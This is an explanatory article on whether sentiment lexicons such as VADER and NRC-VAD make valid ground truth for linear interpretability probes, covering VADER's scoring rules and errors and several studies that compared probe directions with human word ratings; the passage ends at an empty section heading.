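# Using sentiment lexicons such as VADER as ground truth for evaluating interpretability probes

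## Probes, word lists and the argument that joins them

An interpretability probe is a simple function that estimates a concept from the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. The concept might be whether a word is a noun, or it might be sentiment, which is how positive or negative a text is. To test a probe, researchers compare its scores with labels from another source, commonly a sentiment lexicon, which is a list of words with fixed scores. The best-known lexicon is VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary and sEntiment Reasoner), which Hutto and Gilbert released in 2014. It combines the scores of single words into one score for a text, from -1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

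In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labels treated as correct in an evaluation. VADER's scores often serve as ground truth for probes, but VADER makes mistakes, depends mostly on which words occur, and may measure something other than what the model encodes. It is therefore unclear how much a match with VADER shows about a probe.

### Activations and probes

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It gives each token a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so a token's vector gradually picks up information about the text before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each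 activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 1.3 million unlabelled numbers.

A probe turns an activation into a score. Most sentiment probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. If *h* is the activation and *w* the list of weights, the score is

*w* · *h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

One can picture *w* as a direction in activation space, and the score as how far *h* lies along it.

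There are two usual ways to find *w*. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tried both on short film reviews that they generated from a template. Each review contained an adjective and a verb that were either both positive (incredible, enjoyed) or both negative (horrible, hated), and they recorded the activation at the adjective. The mean-difference method averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

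*w* = (mean positive activation) − (mean negative activation)

Logistic regression uses the same labelled activations but searches for the weights. It converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)), and adjusts *w* until that probability is as close as possible to 1 for the positive examples and 0 for the negative ones. Because it uses every example rather than just the two averages, it can separate the classes better where the averages are a poor guide, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. It can also more easily fit accidental features of the training texts, which is one reason researchers test a probe on texts not used to fit it. For the film reviews, the choice between the two methods hardly mattered. In the first layer of GPT2-small, an early language model, Tigges and colleagues found that the two methods gave directions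 with a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% would mean the same direction and 0% a right angle.

As a toy example, suppose each activation has three numbers, and the positive training sentences average (3, 1, 0) while the negative ones average (1, 1, 2). Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives *w* = (2, 0, −2). If the activation for "The soup was wonderful" is (2.5, 4, 0.5), its score is 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 4. To turn the score into a label, the researcher needs a cut-off, and a natural one is halfway between the scores of the two averages. Those scores are 6 and −2, so the cut-off is 2 and the sentence counts as positive. The large middle number had no effect on the score because the positive and negative training sentences have the same average there.

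The soup sentence has several tokens, though, each with its own activation, and researchers differ on which to use. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of a text. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token's. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) builds probes for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories in which a character feels the emotion. It averages from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion such as "nostalgic" has no obvious opposite to subtract, so the paper subtracts the average over the emotions instead.

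A probe's score for a word also depends on the layer. Tigges and colleagues tracked the sentiment score of words like "fail" through GPT2-small in sentences such as "You never fail", and found that it began negative and turned positive after a few layers. A probe on an early layer can therefore score a word roughly as if it stood alone, while a probe on a later layer scores it in the context of its sentence.

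### Labels for a concept without an answer key

A researcher needs training texts sorted into positive and negative to use the mean-difference method, and labels for the test texts to check the finished probe. The reference label is the label a researcher scores the probe against, whether or not it is correct. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of probing, Belinkov (2021) includes the annotated dataset among the defining parts of any probing experiment and warns that a dataset is an imperfect proxy for the task it represents.

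For some concepts, the right label is easy to establish. A probe for correct addition, for example, can be checked against the actual sums. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) probes for whether a model's attempt at a problem passes or fails, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) looks for a truth signal in medical question answering. People can dispute such labels, but they can settle those disputes by checking facts that don't depend on anyone's reaction to the text.

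Sentiment has no answer key, because a sentence like "Our rivals lost again" is good news to some readers and bad news to others. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) says that human emotion judgements involve inference from context, pragmatic reasoning and shared cultural knowledge. People differ in all of these, so even careful readers will often disagree about a text. A researcher who wants one label per text has to average the readers' answers, take a majority vote, or find a substitute for the readers.

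Researchers need a way to measure how well a probe agrees with the reference labels, whatever the source of those labels. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the probe's label matches the reference label. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Suppose two positive texts score 4 and 1, and two negative texts score 3 and −2. With a cut-off of 2, only half the labels are right. AUROC doesn't need a cut-off. The positive text scores higher in three of the four possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Correlation, written *r*, suits reference labels that are numbers rather than classes. It is +1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

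None of these figures means much on its own. Belinkov argues that a probe's score of 87.8, for example, has to be compared with a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the majority class or from a probe on a randomised version of the model. The figures also measure only agreement with the reference label, so a correct probe is marked wrong wherever the label is wrong.

### What a lexicon offers

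A lexicon pairs words with scores or categories. The NRC Emotion Lexicon assigns about 14,000 English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The NRC-VAD lexicon gives average human ratings of 44,728 words for valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how calm or activated it is). VADER adds rules, including some for negation, so that it can score whole sentences. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) recommends it for short, informal text that expresses sentiment in explicit words. Lexicons are attractive mostly for practical reasons. They are free to run, label many texts at once and always give the same text the same score, and anyone can look up which word produced that score. *EmoLoom-2B* (2026) notes that lexicons have long supplied inexpensive labels, though its own method uses them only as a weak training signal and not as fixed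 labels. Another attraction for evaluating probes is that people built these lexicons without the model under study. Sofroniew and colleagues made emotion probes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories the model wrote, and checking such probes only against more labels from the same model would be circular. VADER's word scores predate the model by more than ten years.

### From agreement to validity

The usual argument is that the probe detects sentiment in the model because its scores agree with the lexicon's scores, and the lexicon measures sentiment.

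In a recent example of this reasoning, Sun and colleagues fitted one direction for valence and one for arousal in Llama 3.1-8B, using the model's own ratings of emotion words. They then computed each NRC-VAD word's position along the two directions. These positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, and they took both results as support for the directions capturing dimensions a person would recognise. Squaring the correlations gives the shared variance, which is about half for valence and about a twentieth for arousal. With 44,728 words, even a correlation of 0.23 is far beyond chance, so statistical significance does little to distinguish a strong match from a weak one. Sun and colleagues also tested the directions by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to change what it writes.

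Taken by itself, the step from agreement to "the probe reads the concept" needs up to four assumptions:

1. The accuracy assumption is that the lexicon's labels are mostly right about the concept in the texts used. Keeman describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched, the coffee cold, and a man's photo next to a small urn. A human reader recognises grief at once. A word list finds only "cold", which refers to the coffee. A probe that scored this scene as strongly negative would be correct, and a comparison with the lexicon could still mark it as wrong.

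2. The independence assumption is that probe and lexicon agree because of the concept, and not because both respond to the same words. In "I am furious", as Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, points out, a probe may have detected anger or may have detected the word "furious". A lexicon certainly responds to the word, so its agreement cannot tell the two apart. Words alone can go a long way: in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe put 63.6% of test texts in the right emotion class, where guessing would manage 10%, and a classifier that had only weighted word counts to go on reached 54.6%.

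3. The matching assumption is that the concept the lexicon measures is the one the probe is said to read in the model. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a cheerful message from a user who feels great, has taken some Tylenol and would like more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, the "terrified" probe rose in the later layers. A sentiment lexicon has no entry for a dose and gives both messages the same score. Neither result need be an error, because the lexicon scores the tone of the message and the probe, on their interpretation, reflects the model's assessment of the situation.

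4. The use assumption is that the model's own computation relies on what the probe reads. Suppose an annoyed customer asks when the next train leaves. The activations may well carry the annoyance, and a probe may read it correctly, while the model gives exactly the answer it would have given to a polite customer.

In practice, the accuracy and independence assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A lexicon is most reliable on texts like "I am furious", where an explicit word states the emotion, but a probe for words and a probe for meaning produce the same scores on these texts. Selecting easy texts to get trustworthy labels therefore makes it harder to find out whether the probe responds to words or meaning.

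Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because the same low correlation with VADER can have different causes. The probe may be poor, or the texts may resemble the scene with the urn, where the lexicon has almost no words to score, or the Tylenol message, where the two scores measure different things.

A claim about a probe needs the use assumption only when it is about the model's behaviour. A company that has a probe that sorts incoming messages well by tone can ignore whether the model ever uses the same information. Khan and colleagues explicitly note that a language model may encode information associated with an emotion without using it to predict sentiment. But the assumption is necessary for a claim such as that a model refused a request because it represented the request as unpleasant. Even close agreement with a lexicon cannot support that claim, because the comparison doesn't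 involve the model's output. To test it, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

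## How VADER and similar lexicons turn text into a score

Whether the accuracy assumption holds depends on how a lexicon produces its labels. Human raters scored the words in VADER's lexicon, and its authors wrote the rules for combining those scores. They took some of the numbers in the rules from experiments and chose the rest themselves.

### How the words got their scores

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built VADER by combining three older word lists with emoticons, acronyms such as "LOL" and slang such as "meh", for a total of more than 9,000 candidates. Ten paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each candidate from -4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). A word's score is the average of its ten ratings. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9 and "great" 3.1, while "sucks" scores -1.5 and "horrible" -2.5.

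The workers had to pass a reading test and a training session, and each batch of 25 items included five with known ratings to catch careless work. They earned a bonus for staying close to the group average, and the instructions asked them to choose the score that "most other people" would give. In pilot tests, this wording brought the ratings closer together without moving the averages much. The scores are therefore estimates of a consensus, and their spread probably understates how much people's own reactions to a word differ.

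Hutto and Gilbert kept every candidate whose average was not zero and whose standard deviation was below 2.5, which left just over 7,500. This is a loose filter. If eight of the ten raters call a word neutral and two give it +1, its average is 0.2. That is enough to include the word in the lexicon, and just enough for VADER to label a text "positive" if it has no other scored words. The lexicon file also lists each word's standard deviation and ten raw ratings, but according to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* the algorithm uses only the average, so disagreement among the raters doesn't reduce the weight of a word in the lexicon.

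### The rules and the formula

The raters saw each word without a sentence around it, so VADER needs rules for context. To find them, Hutto and Gilbert used another sentiment tool to pick the 400 most positive and 400 most negative tweets from a set of 10,000. Two experts studied what made these tweets sound stronger or weaker, and identified exclamation marks, capitals, degree words such as "extremely", the word "but", and negation. Hutto and Gilbert then wrote variations on 30 tweets, such as "Yay. Another good phone interview." with and without exclamation marks, and 30 workers rated them. On average, replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark raised the intensity by 0.291 points, adding a degree word raised it by 0.293, and using capitals raised it by 0.733.

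NLTK, a widely used Python library for processing language, includes a version of VADER whose code is public. As Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, wrote it, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Look up each word. A word that is not in the lexicon scores 0.
2. If a scored word is in capitals and the text as a whole is not, move its score 0.733 further from zero.
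3. Check the three words before it. "Very", "quite" and more than forty other words move the score 0.293 further from zero, and words such as "slightly" and "hardly" move it 0.293 closer. The effect shrinks to 95% at a distance of two words and 90% at three. A negation such as "not" or "never" multiplies the score by -0.74.
4. If the text contains "but", halve the scores before it and multiply those after it by 1.5.
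5. Add up the scores. Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the sum another 0.292 from zero.
6. Convert the sum *x* into the compound score, *x* / √(*x*² + 15).

The last step keeps the result between -1 and +1. For "good" it gives 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15) = 1.9 / 4.314 = 0.440. Hutto and Gilbert call a text positive if it scores at least 0.05, negative if it scores -0.05 or lower, and neutral in between.

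| Text | Sum *x* | Compound score |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.9 | 0.440 |
| very good | 1.9 + 0.293 = 2.193 | 0.493 |
| good! | 1.9 + 0.292 = 2.192 | 0.493 |
| not good | 1.9 × -0.74 = -1.406 | -0.341 |
| The food here is great, but the service is horrible | 3.1 × 0.5 - 2.5 × 1.5 = -2.2 | -0.494 |

These figures fit the project's own output. VADER's *Python Code Example* prints 0.4404 for "The book was good." and 0.3832 for "The book was kind of good." A sum of 1.9 - 0.293 gives the second score after normalization.

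Researchers who use VADER for reference labels need to state the version and the cut-offs. The *About the Scoring* page of VADER's documentation gives the cut-offs as ±0.5, while the paper gives ±0.05. The ±0.5 is probably a misprint, but anyone who follows it will label both "good" and "very good" neutral, because their sums fall below the 2.24 needed for a compound score of 0.5. Different releases can also give the same sentence different scores. For "Today only kinda sux! But I'll get by, lol", the documentation gives 0.223, while the project's README, as copied on Ecosyste.ms' *vadersentiment* page, gives 0.525.

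The word scores and the increments for capitals, degree words and exclamation marks are based on human ratings, though the code simplifies them. In the experiment a second exclamation mark added only 0.215 and a third 0.208, but the code adds 0.292 for each. VADER's developers chose the other parts themselves: which words count as negations, the three-word window, the weights around "but", the 15 in the formula and the cut-offs. The paper's table of measured effects also has no entry for the -0.74 negation multiplier.

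The rules matter less than the word scores. When Hutto and Gilbert added the rules to all the lexicons and machine-learning models in their comparison, the correlation with human ratings rose by 5.2% on average. A researcher who evaluates a probe against VADER is still mostly comparing it with a weighted count of words.

### Texts that VADER misreads

Hutto and Gilbert estimate that checking the three words before a sentiment word catches nearly 90% of the cases in which a negation reverses its meaning. Their example of a negated sentence is "The food here isn't really all that great", but the NLTK code misses the negation because "isn't" is four words before "great". "Really" is close enough to count and adds 0.264, so the sum is 3.364 and the compound score is 0.656, higher than for "great" alone.

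VADER also misjudges negation inside the window. "Not great" usually expresses mild disappointment, but VADER multiplies the 3.1 for "great" by -0.74 to get -2.294, which gives a compound score of -0.510. That is well below "sucks" (-0.361) and close to "horrible" (-0.542). The documentation's example "At least it isn't a horrible book." scores 0.431, almost the same as "The book was good." "Hardly good" gets a positive score, 0.383, because the code treats "hardly" as weakening "good" rather than negating it.

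The NLTK code also appears to have a bug. It finds a word's position by searching for the word's first occurrence, so when a word appears twice, the code applies the first context to both. In "The food was not good but the wine was good", it scores the second "good" as if it also followed "not". The sentence gets -0.588 instead of the 0.485 that the intended rules would give.

Other errors have nothing to do with the rules:

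- *Sarcasm.* "Great, it's Monday again" scores 0.625, exactly like sincere praise. The code has a hand-written entry for "yeah right", worth -2, and a few other idioms. "Under the weather" and "break a leg" appear only in a comment about future work.
- *Words with two senses.* "The bakery has closed for good" scores 0.440. Hutto and Gilbert discuss the problem themselves, with a contract that has a catch and a fisherman who sells his catch, but VADER stores one score per word.
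- *Reported speech.* "My neighbour calls every film horrible" scores -0.542, though the writer may love films and find the neighbour funny.
- *Feeling without feeling words.* "He still lays two places for dinner" has no scored word and gets 0.

The zero in the last example is a problem for evaluating probes. VADER also gives 0 to "The train has six carriages", and to a text whose positive and negative words cancel out. A text labeled "neutral" may therefore have no sentiment, mixed sentiment, or sentiment the lexicon cannot detect. Researchers who drop the neutral texts to get a clean set of positives and negatives also drop most of the texts that express a feeling indirectly.

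### What other lexicons store

"Lexicon" covers resources that differ a good deal in what they record about a word.

| Lexicon | Size | What it stores for a word | Rules for context |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | about 7,500 words and symbols | one score from -4 to +4 | yes |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | about 14,000 words | which of eight emotions, and of positive and negative, the word belongs to | no |
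| NRC-VAD | 44,728 words | average human ratings, including valence and arousal | no |
| LIWC (2015 version) | 6,548 words | which of 85 categories the word belongs to | no |

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program that psychologists and social scientists use to count how many words in a text fall into categories such as positive and negative emotion. The version that Hutto and Gilbert examined listed 406 positive words and 499 negative words, without rating their strength. "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" get the same score because each contains one positive word. "Good" and "not good" also get the same score if a researcher counts only the positive words.

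Emotion categories must be mapped to positive, negative or neutral before they can serve as sentiment labels. Using the NRC Emotion Lexicon in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) counted joy and trust as positive, sadness, anger, disgust and fear as negative, and surprise and anticipation as neutral. This mapping is reasonable, but it labels even an unpleasant surprise as neutral, a choice that no rater made.

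NRC-VAD leaves even more to the researcher, because it rates words but has no method for combining the ratings. Sun and colleagues did not need one, because they compared their directions with the ratings one word at a time. A researcher could label sentences by averaging their words' ratings, but a plain average does not reverse the rating of "good" after "not". Agreement with NRC-VAD therefore shows that a probe orders single words much as people do, but does not test its scores for whole sentences.

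### How well the scores match human judgement

The best-known figures for VADER come from Hutto and Gilbert's own test on 4,200 tweets. Twenty trained workers rated each tweet, and Hutto and Gilbert treated the average rating as the correct answer. VADER's scores correlated with that average at 0.881, and an individual rater's scores at 0.888. Hutto and Gilbert also sorted the tweets into positive, neutral and negative and computed F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of texts deserving a label that get it). VADER's F1 was 0.96, and the individual raters' was 0.84.

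The claim that VADER "outperforms" human raters is weaker than it sounds. One person's rating of a tweet includes that person's quirks, which averaging over twenty people mostly removes. VADER's word scores are themselves averages over ten people, so much of that noise is already gone. The test also favoured VADER because workers recruited and trained by the same procedure rated both the words and the tweets, and because 200 of the tweets were artificial, written to contain the features that VADER's rules handle.

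Hutto and Gilbert also collected ratings for sentences from film reviews, product reviews and *New York Times* opinion articles. They report that VADER generalised better than the other lexicons, and that in three of four cases it did at least as well across domains as machine-learning models on the kind of text they were trained on. However, those models were simple by today's standards, and the figures of 0.881 and 0.96 apply only to tweets.

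Results for lexicons in general vary widely with the kind of text. In *SENTECON*, Lin and Morency (2023) trained a simple linear classifier on counts of LIWC categories in each text. They compared it with one trained on scores from their own method, which scores the same categories using a language model's representation of the whole sentence.

| Task | Always guessing the commonest class | LIWC counts | Lin and Morency's method |
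|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 50.0% | 76.7% | 84.2% |
| Sentiment of single sentences from film reviews | 49.9% | 67.8% | 86.5% |
| Sentiment of lines from the TV series *Friends* | 48.1% | 49.5% | 57.6% |
| Emotion of lines from *Friends* | 48.1% | 46.5% | 47.7% |

A full review has room for many listed words, so errors on single words can partly cancel, but a line of dialogue has room for few, and its tone often depends on the lines before it. On the *Friends* lines, LIWC counts were hardly better than guessing for sentiment and slightly worse for emotion. These results don't directly measure VADER's accuracy, since VADER has word strengths and rules that LIWC lacks, but they show that a lexicon's accuracy on conversation can't be inferred from its accuracy on reviews.

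Lin and Morency also had six people rate how strongly each of 52 LIWC categories was present in 100 *Friends* sentences. The sentence-based scores correlated much better with these ratings than LIWC's word counts did. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the language model on the *Friends* data, the word counts correlated better, so taking account of context does not guarantee scores that match people's judgments.

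### Errors that differ between men and women

All of these comparisons treat the reader's view of a text as correct, but Smirnov and colleagues used the writer's. They collected 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood, and sorted 16 of the moods into positive and negative. They ran VADER, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, LIWC, several trained classifiers and nine openly available language models on the posts, and compared the errors for men and women. They counted a "valence error" when a tool gave the opposite sentiment to the writer's tag, and a "salience error" when it classified an emotional post as neutral.

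Smirnov and colleagues found significantly more valence errors on men's posts in all 18 combinations of a lexicon or trained classifier with positive or negative sentiment. They had fixed this analysis in advance. They later added language models as an exploratory test and found the same pattern in every one. The largest language model had 30 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether frontier models share the bias.

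A gap like this can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose men and women write equally many sad posts, and a tool misses 30% of the women's and 36% of the men's. It finds 70 of every 100 sad posts by women and 64 of every 100 by men, so women appear to write about 9% more of them. Smirnov and colleagues calculated this false difference for every combination of tool and mood. It exceeded 10% in almost half of the combinations and reached about 50%. On average, it was largest for "excited" (24%) and smallest for "annoyed" (4%).

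Human readers also make more errors on men's texts. In a separate set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, annotators guessed a blanked-out emotion word, and 27.8% of the labels were wrong for men's texts, compared with 23.6% for women's. Some of the errors may therefore come from what men leave out of their writing, and no one reading only the text could avoid those. Whatever the cause, if VADER supplied the labels, a probe that read men's and women's posts equally well would seem to do worse on the men's.

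### From tweets to transcripts and stories

Hutto and Gilbert designed VADER for social media, where texts are short and people often state their feelings outright. They suggest that older lexicons classified too many tweets as neutral because they lacked the emoticons, slang and abbreviations that VADER includes. Stories and chatbot replies contain far fewer of these, so VADER's main advantage over older lexicons is probably smaller there.

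Length is a more basic problem, because the compound score depends on the sum of the word scores, not their average. A sum of 20 gives a compound score of 0.982, and a sum of 40 gives 0.995. Long texts therefore cluster near -1 and +1, and a slight surplus of pleasant words is enough to put a long, mixed story at the top of the scale. The "but" rule also works poorly on long texts, because the NLTK code looks for the first "but" in the whole text. If that "but" is in the opening sentence of a 500-word story, almost every word after it gets extra weight.

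VADER's README suggests splitting long texts into sentences and scoring each one. This fixes the "but" problem and most of the crowding near ±1. However, a sentence such as "She closed the door and sat down" then gets 0, regardless of what has just happened in the story. By contrast, the activations that Sofroniew and colleagues averaged for their emotion probes can reflect everything that has happened to the character so far.

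Transcripts of conversations with an assistant contain polite phrases that have little to do with the content. A reply that begins "Great question" and otherwise uses only words that VADER does not list scores 0.625, whether the question was about holiday plans or funeral costs. If the reply quotes a user's complaint, the user's words count towards the assistant's score. A researcher who uses VADER on transcripts has to decide whose words to score and whether to remove the polite phrases, and those decisions can change the reference labels.

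## How studies of language models have used lexicons to check probes

A researcher can compare a probe with a lexicon on single words or on whole texts. For single words, the researcher runs the model on words such as "holiday" or "funeral" and correlates the probe's scores with people's ratings of the same words. For whole texts, such as reviews or conversations, the researcher compares the probe's score for each text with the score computed by a lexicon such as VADER. Several published studies use word ratings, but whole-text comparisons are hard to find.

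### Ratings of single words

The case for word ratings is that people made them without the model and rated nearly the same property that a valence probe is supposed to measure. Each word is rated on its own, so mistakes in combining words, such as VADER's handling of "isn't really all that great", cannot affect the result. Most words in NRC-VAD do not name an emotion, so a direction that picks out only a few dozen emotion words would do badly on the full list.

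Sun and colleagues could make good use of this breadth because they built their directions from other material. In Llama 3.1-8B, they worked as follows:

1. They took texts from GoEmotions, a collection with labels for 27 emotions and for neutral texts, and kept the texts with exactly one label.
2. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of its texts and subtracted the average for the neutral texts. This gave 27 emotion vectors in each layer.
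3. They asked the model to rate the 27 emotion names for valence and arousal from -1 to +1, and averaged its answers to three differently worded prompts. "Joy" received 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and "sadness" -0.80 and -0.60.
4. They summarised the emotion vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, then combined these components into one direction that predicted the valence ratings and another that predicted the arousal ratings.

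On the 27 emotions, the directions correlated with the model's ratings at *r* = 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These figures are weak evidence because the regression fitted the directions to those same ratings. The 44,728 words in NRC-VAD are a much harder test. On those words, the correlation peaked at 0.71 for valence, in layer 6, and at 0.23 for arousal, in layer 7.

Picking the best of 32 layers hardly inflates these figures by chance, because with so many words the standard error is below 0.005. But each layer has its own directions, and the peaks describe only two layers. The paper's picture of the emotions arranged in a circle comes from layer 31, and a good match in layer 6 is weak evidence about the directions in layer 31.

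Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between valence and arousal to the lack of context. They argue that a word's pleasantness is fairly stable, while its arousal depends on the situation. "Waiting", for example, may be calm in a garden and tense in a hospital. This is plausible, but NRC-VAD's raters also saw the words without context, so their arousal ratings reflect what people can infer from the word alone.

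The choice of emotions may be a better explanation. The model gave negative arousal to only two of the 27 emotion names, disappointment and sadness, so the regression had almost no examples of calm to learn from and may have found a poor arousal direction. Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. When Sun and colleagues replaced the model's ratings of the 27 names with NRC-VAD's human ratings, the new valence direction had a cosine similarity above 0.90 with the old one in every layer. For arousal, they report only that the similarity stayed above 0.65, so the old and new directions could be almost 50 degrees apart.

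### Ratings of emotion concepts

Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion concepts, rather than general vocabulary, with human ratings. They ran PCA on their 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in a human study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

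PCA used no human ratings, so the components were not fitted to them. The small number of emotions makes the figures imprecise, though. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and from 0.46 to 0.80 for arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues call the result a "sanity check" and not particularly surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, might show a similar structure if it processed their stories or even just the emotion words. "Sanity check" is an apt description, because if joy and panic had landed at the same end of the first component, something would probably have been wrong with the vectors. But a correlation of 0.81 could come from either the model's understanding of a character's situation or a general tendency to place related words together. Stronger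 evidence comes from the paper's other experiments, such as the one with the Tylenol dose.

Similar comparisons in open models show that the result can depend heavily on the layer and the training stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) built emotion vectors in Apertus 8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each model. In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with human valence ratings through the first half of the layers, but the correlation reached 0.17 at layer 18 and passed 0.60 at layer 21. In Gemma, the correlation fell sharply around layer 18, although the arrangement of the emotions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's stories also gave cleaner valence directions in both models than Apertus's did. A correlation from one layer and one set of stories can therefore make a method look much better or worse than it is.

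*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used ANEW, an older set of human word ratings, for 17 emotions. It reduced the model's emotion representations to a two-dimensional map, then rotated and rescaled the map to fit the human ratings as closely as possible. The match was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. Because even a meaningless map may fit 17 points after rotation, a fair significance test has to fit the map to shuffled ratings in the same way. Under such a test, a significant result means that the match is better than chance, which is weak evidence that the model organises emotions as people do.

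### Using one word list to build and test a direction

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, used NRC-VAD both to build their directions and to test them. They wanted to control a robot's face from a language model's activations while the model was still producing its reply. For valence, they considered only the words in the lexicon that the model stores as a single token, and took the 50 most pleasant and 50 most unpleasant. They looked up each word's vector in the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for the next token. The valence direction was the average vector of the pleasant words minus that of the unpleasant words. They built directions for arousal and for dominance, which is how much control a word suggests, in the same way.

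To test the directions, they used 300 other words from NRC-VAD, 100 for each dimension. The figures below are Spearman correlations, which compare how the words rank rather than their exact scores.

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.773 | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.755 | 0.792 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.567 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.708 |
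| Gemma-2-2B | 0.802 | 0.650 | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.837 | 0.665 | 0.663 |

The arousal figure for Llama-3.1-8B is far above the 0.23 that Sun and colleagues found in a version of the same model. This is further evidence against the idea that isolated words carry too little information about arousal, although the two tests differ. Liu and colleagues fitted their direction to human ratings and used the unembedding matrix rather than activations from an early layer. They also grouped the test words by the dimension on which each word stands out most, so the arousal words were probably more extreme than the average entry in the lexicon, and therefore easier to rank.

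The smallest model has the highest valence correlation, so the test apparently doesn't require much language ability. It also involves no text, because a word's unembedding vector is the same wherever the word occurs. The correlations support the claim that the model's vocabulary contains a valence direction, but they don't test whether activations along that direction follow the valence of a sentence.

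Using the same lexicon both to build and to test a probe risks circularity. If Liu and colleagues had tested the valence direction on the same 100 words they used to build it, good agreement would have meant very little. Each word's vector contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a linear rule can almost always separate 100 words into any two groups, even groups drawn at random. Testing on other words avoids this problem because a direction that only fits chance patterns in the first 100 words will score near zero on new ones.

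But holding words out leaves several weaknesses in place:

- *Related words.* If "happy" helps to build the direction and "happiness" is in the test, the test word is only nominally new. Language models tend to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Success on "happiness" may then require little more than closeness to "happy". Keeping whole families of related words on one side of the split would make the test harder.
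- *Shared errors.* The same rating procedure produced the scores of both groups of words. If the raters consistently marked formal words as less pleasant than they are, a direction that picked up formality would be rewarded in the test as well.
- *Properties that go along with the rating.* Suppose common words tend to be rated as more pleasant, with a correlation of 0.3. A direction that tracked frequency perfectly and ignored pleasantness would correlate with the ratings at 0.3, on new words and old words alike.
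- *Missing context.* New words are still single words, so the test still doesn't cover whole sentences.

Word frequency can confound results based on a lexicon. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) used NRC-VAD to sort emotions into positive and negative, and found that the model's early layers favoured the positive ones. The paper notes that frequency alone could produce this difference, because a model might promote common words from the start, whatever their valence. After controlling for frequency, it still found the advantage for positive emotions at the first layer in all four variants of its 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. Studies that correlate a probe with word ratings can also control for frequency.

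Another remedy is to build the direction from something other than a word list. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used nine short stories, one for each emotion category, and 50 paraphrases of each. The resulting direction reached an AUROC of 0.832 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that people had labelled as positive or negative. Logistic regression with 5,000 labelled examples reached 0.837. The direction also recovered valence from a lexicon, while random directions performed at chance. This method does not deliberately use the lexicon's words to build the direction, though stories about joy and grief will still contain some of them. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with ordinary word embeddings would be more informative, given the structure that Sofroniew and colleagues expect to find in them.

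Liu and colleagues addressed the lack of context in a separate experiment. They wrote 200 sets of short passages in which the same positive remark followed either a pleasant event, which made it sincere, or an unpleasant one, which made it sarcastic. On a scale from -1 to +1, the valence reading was 0.19 lower on average for the sarcastic remark. A lexicon given only the remark would score it the same in both cases. However, the lower reading may have come from the negative tone of the preceding event rather than from the model detecting sarcasm.

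### Lexicon scores for whole texts

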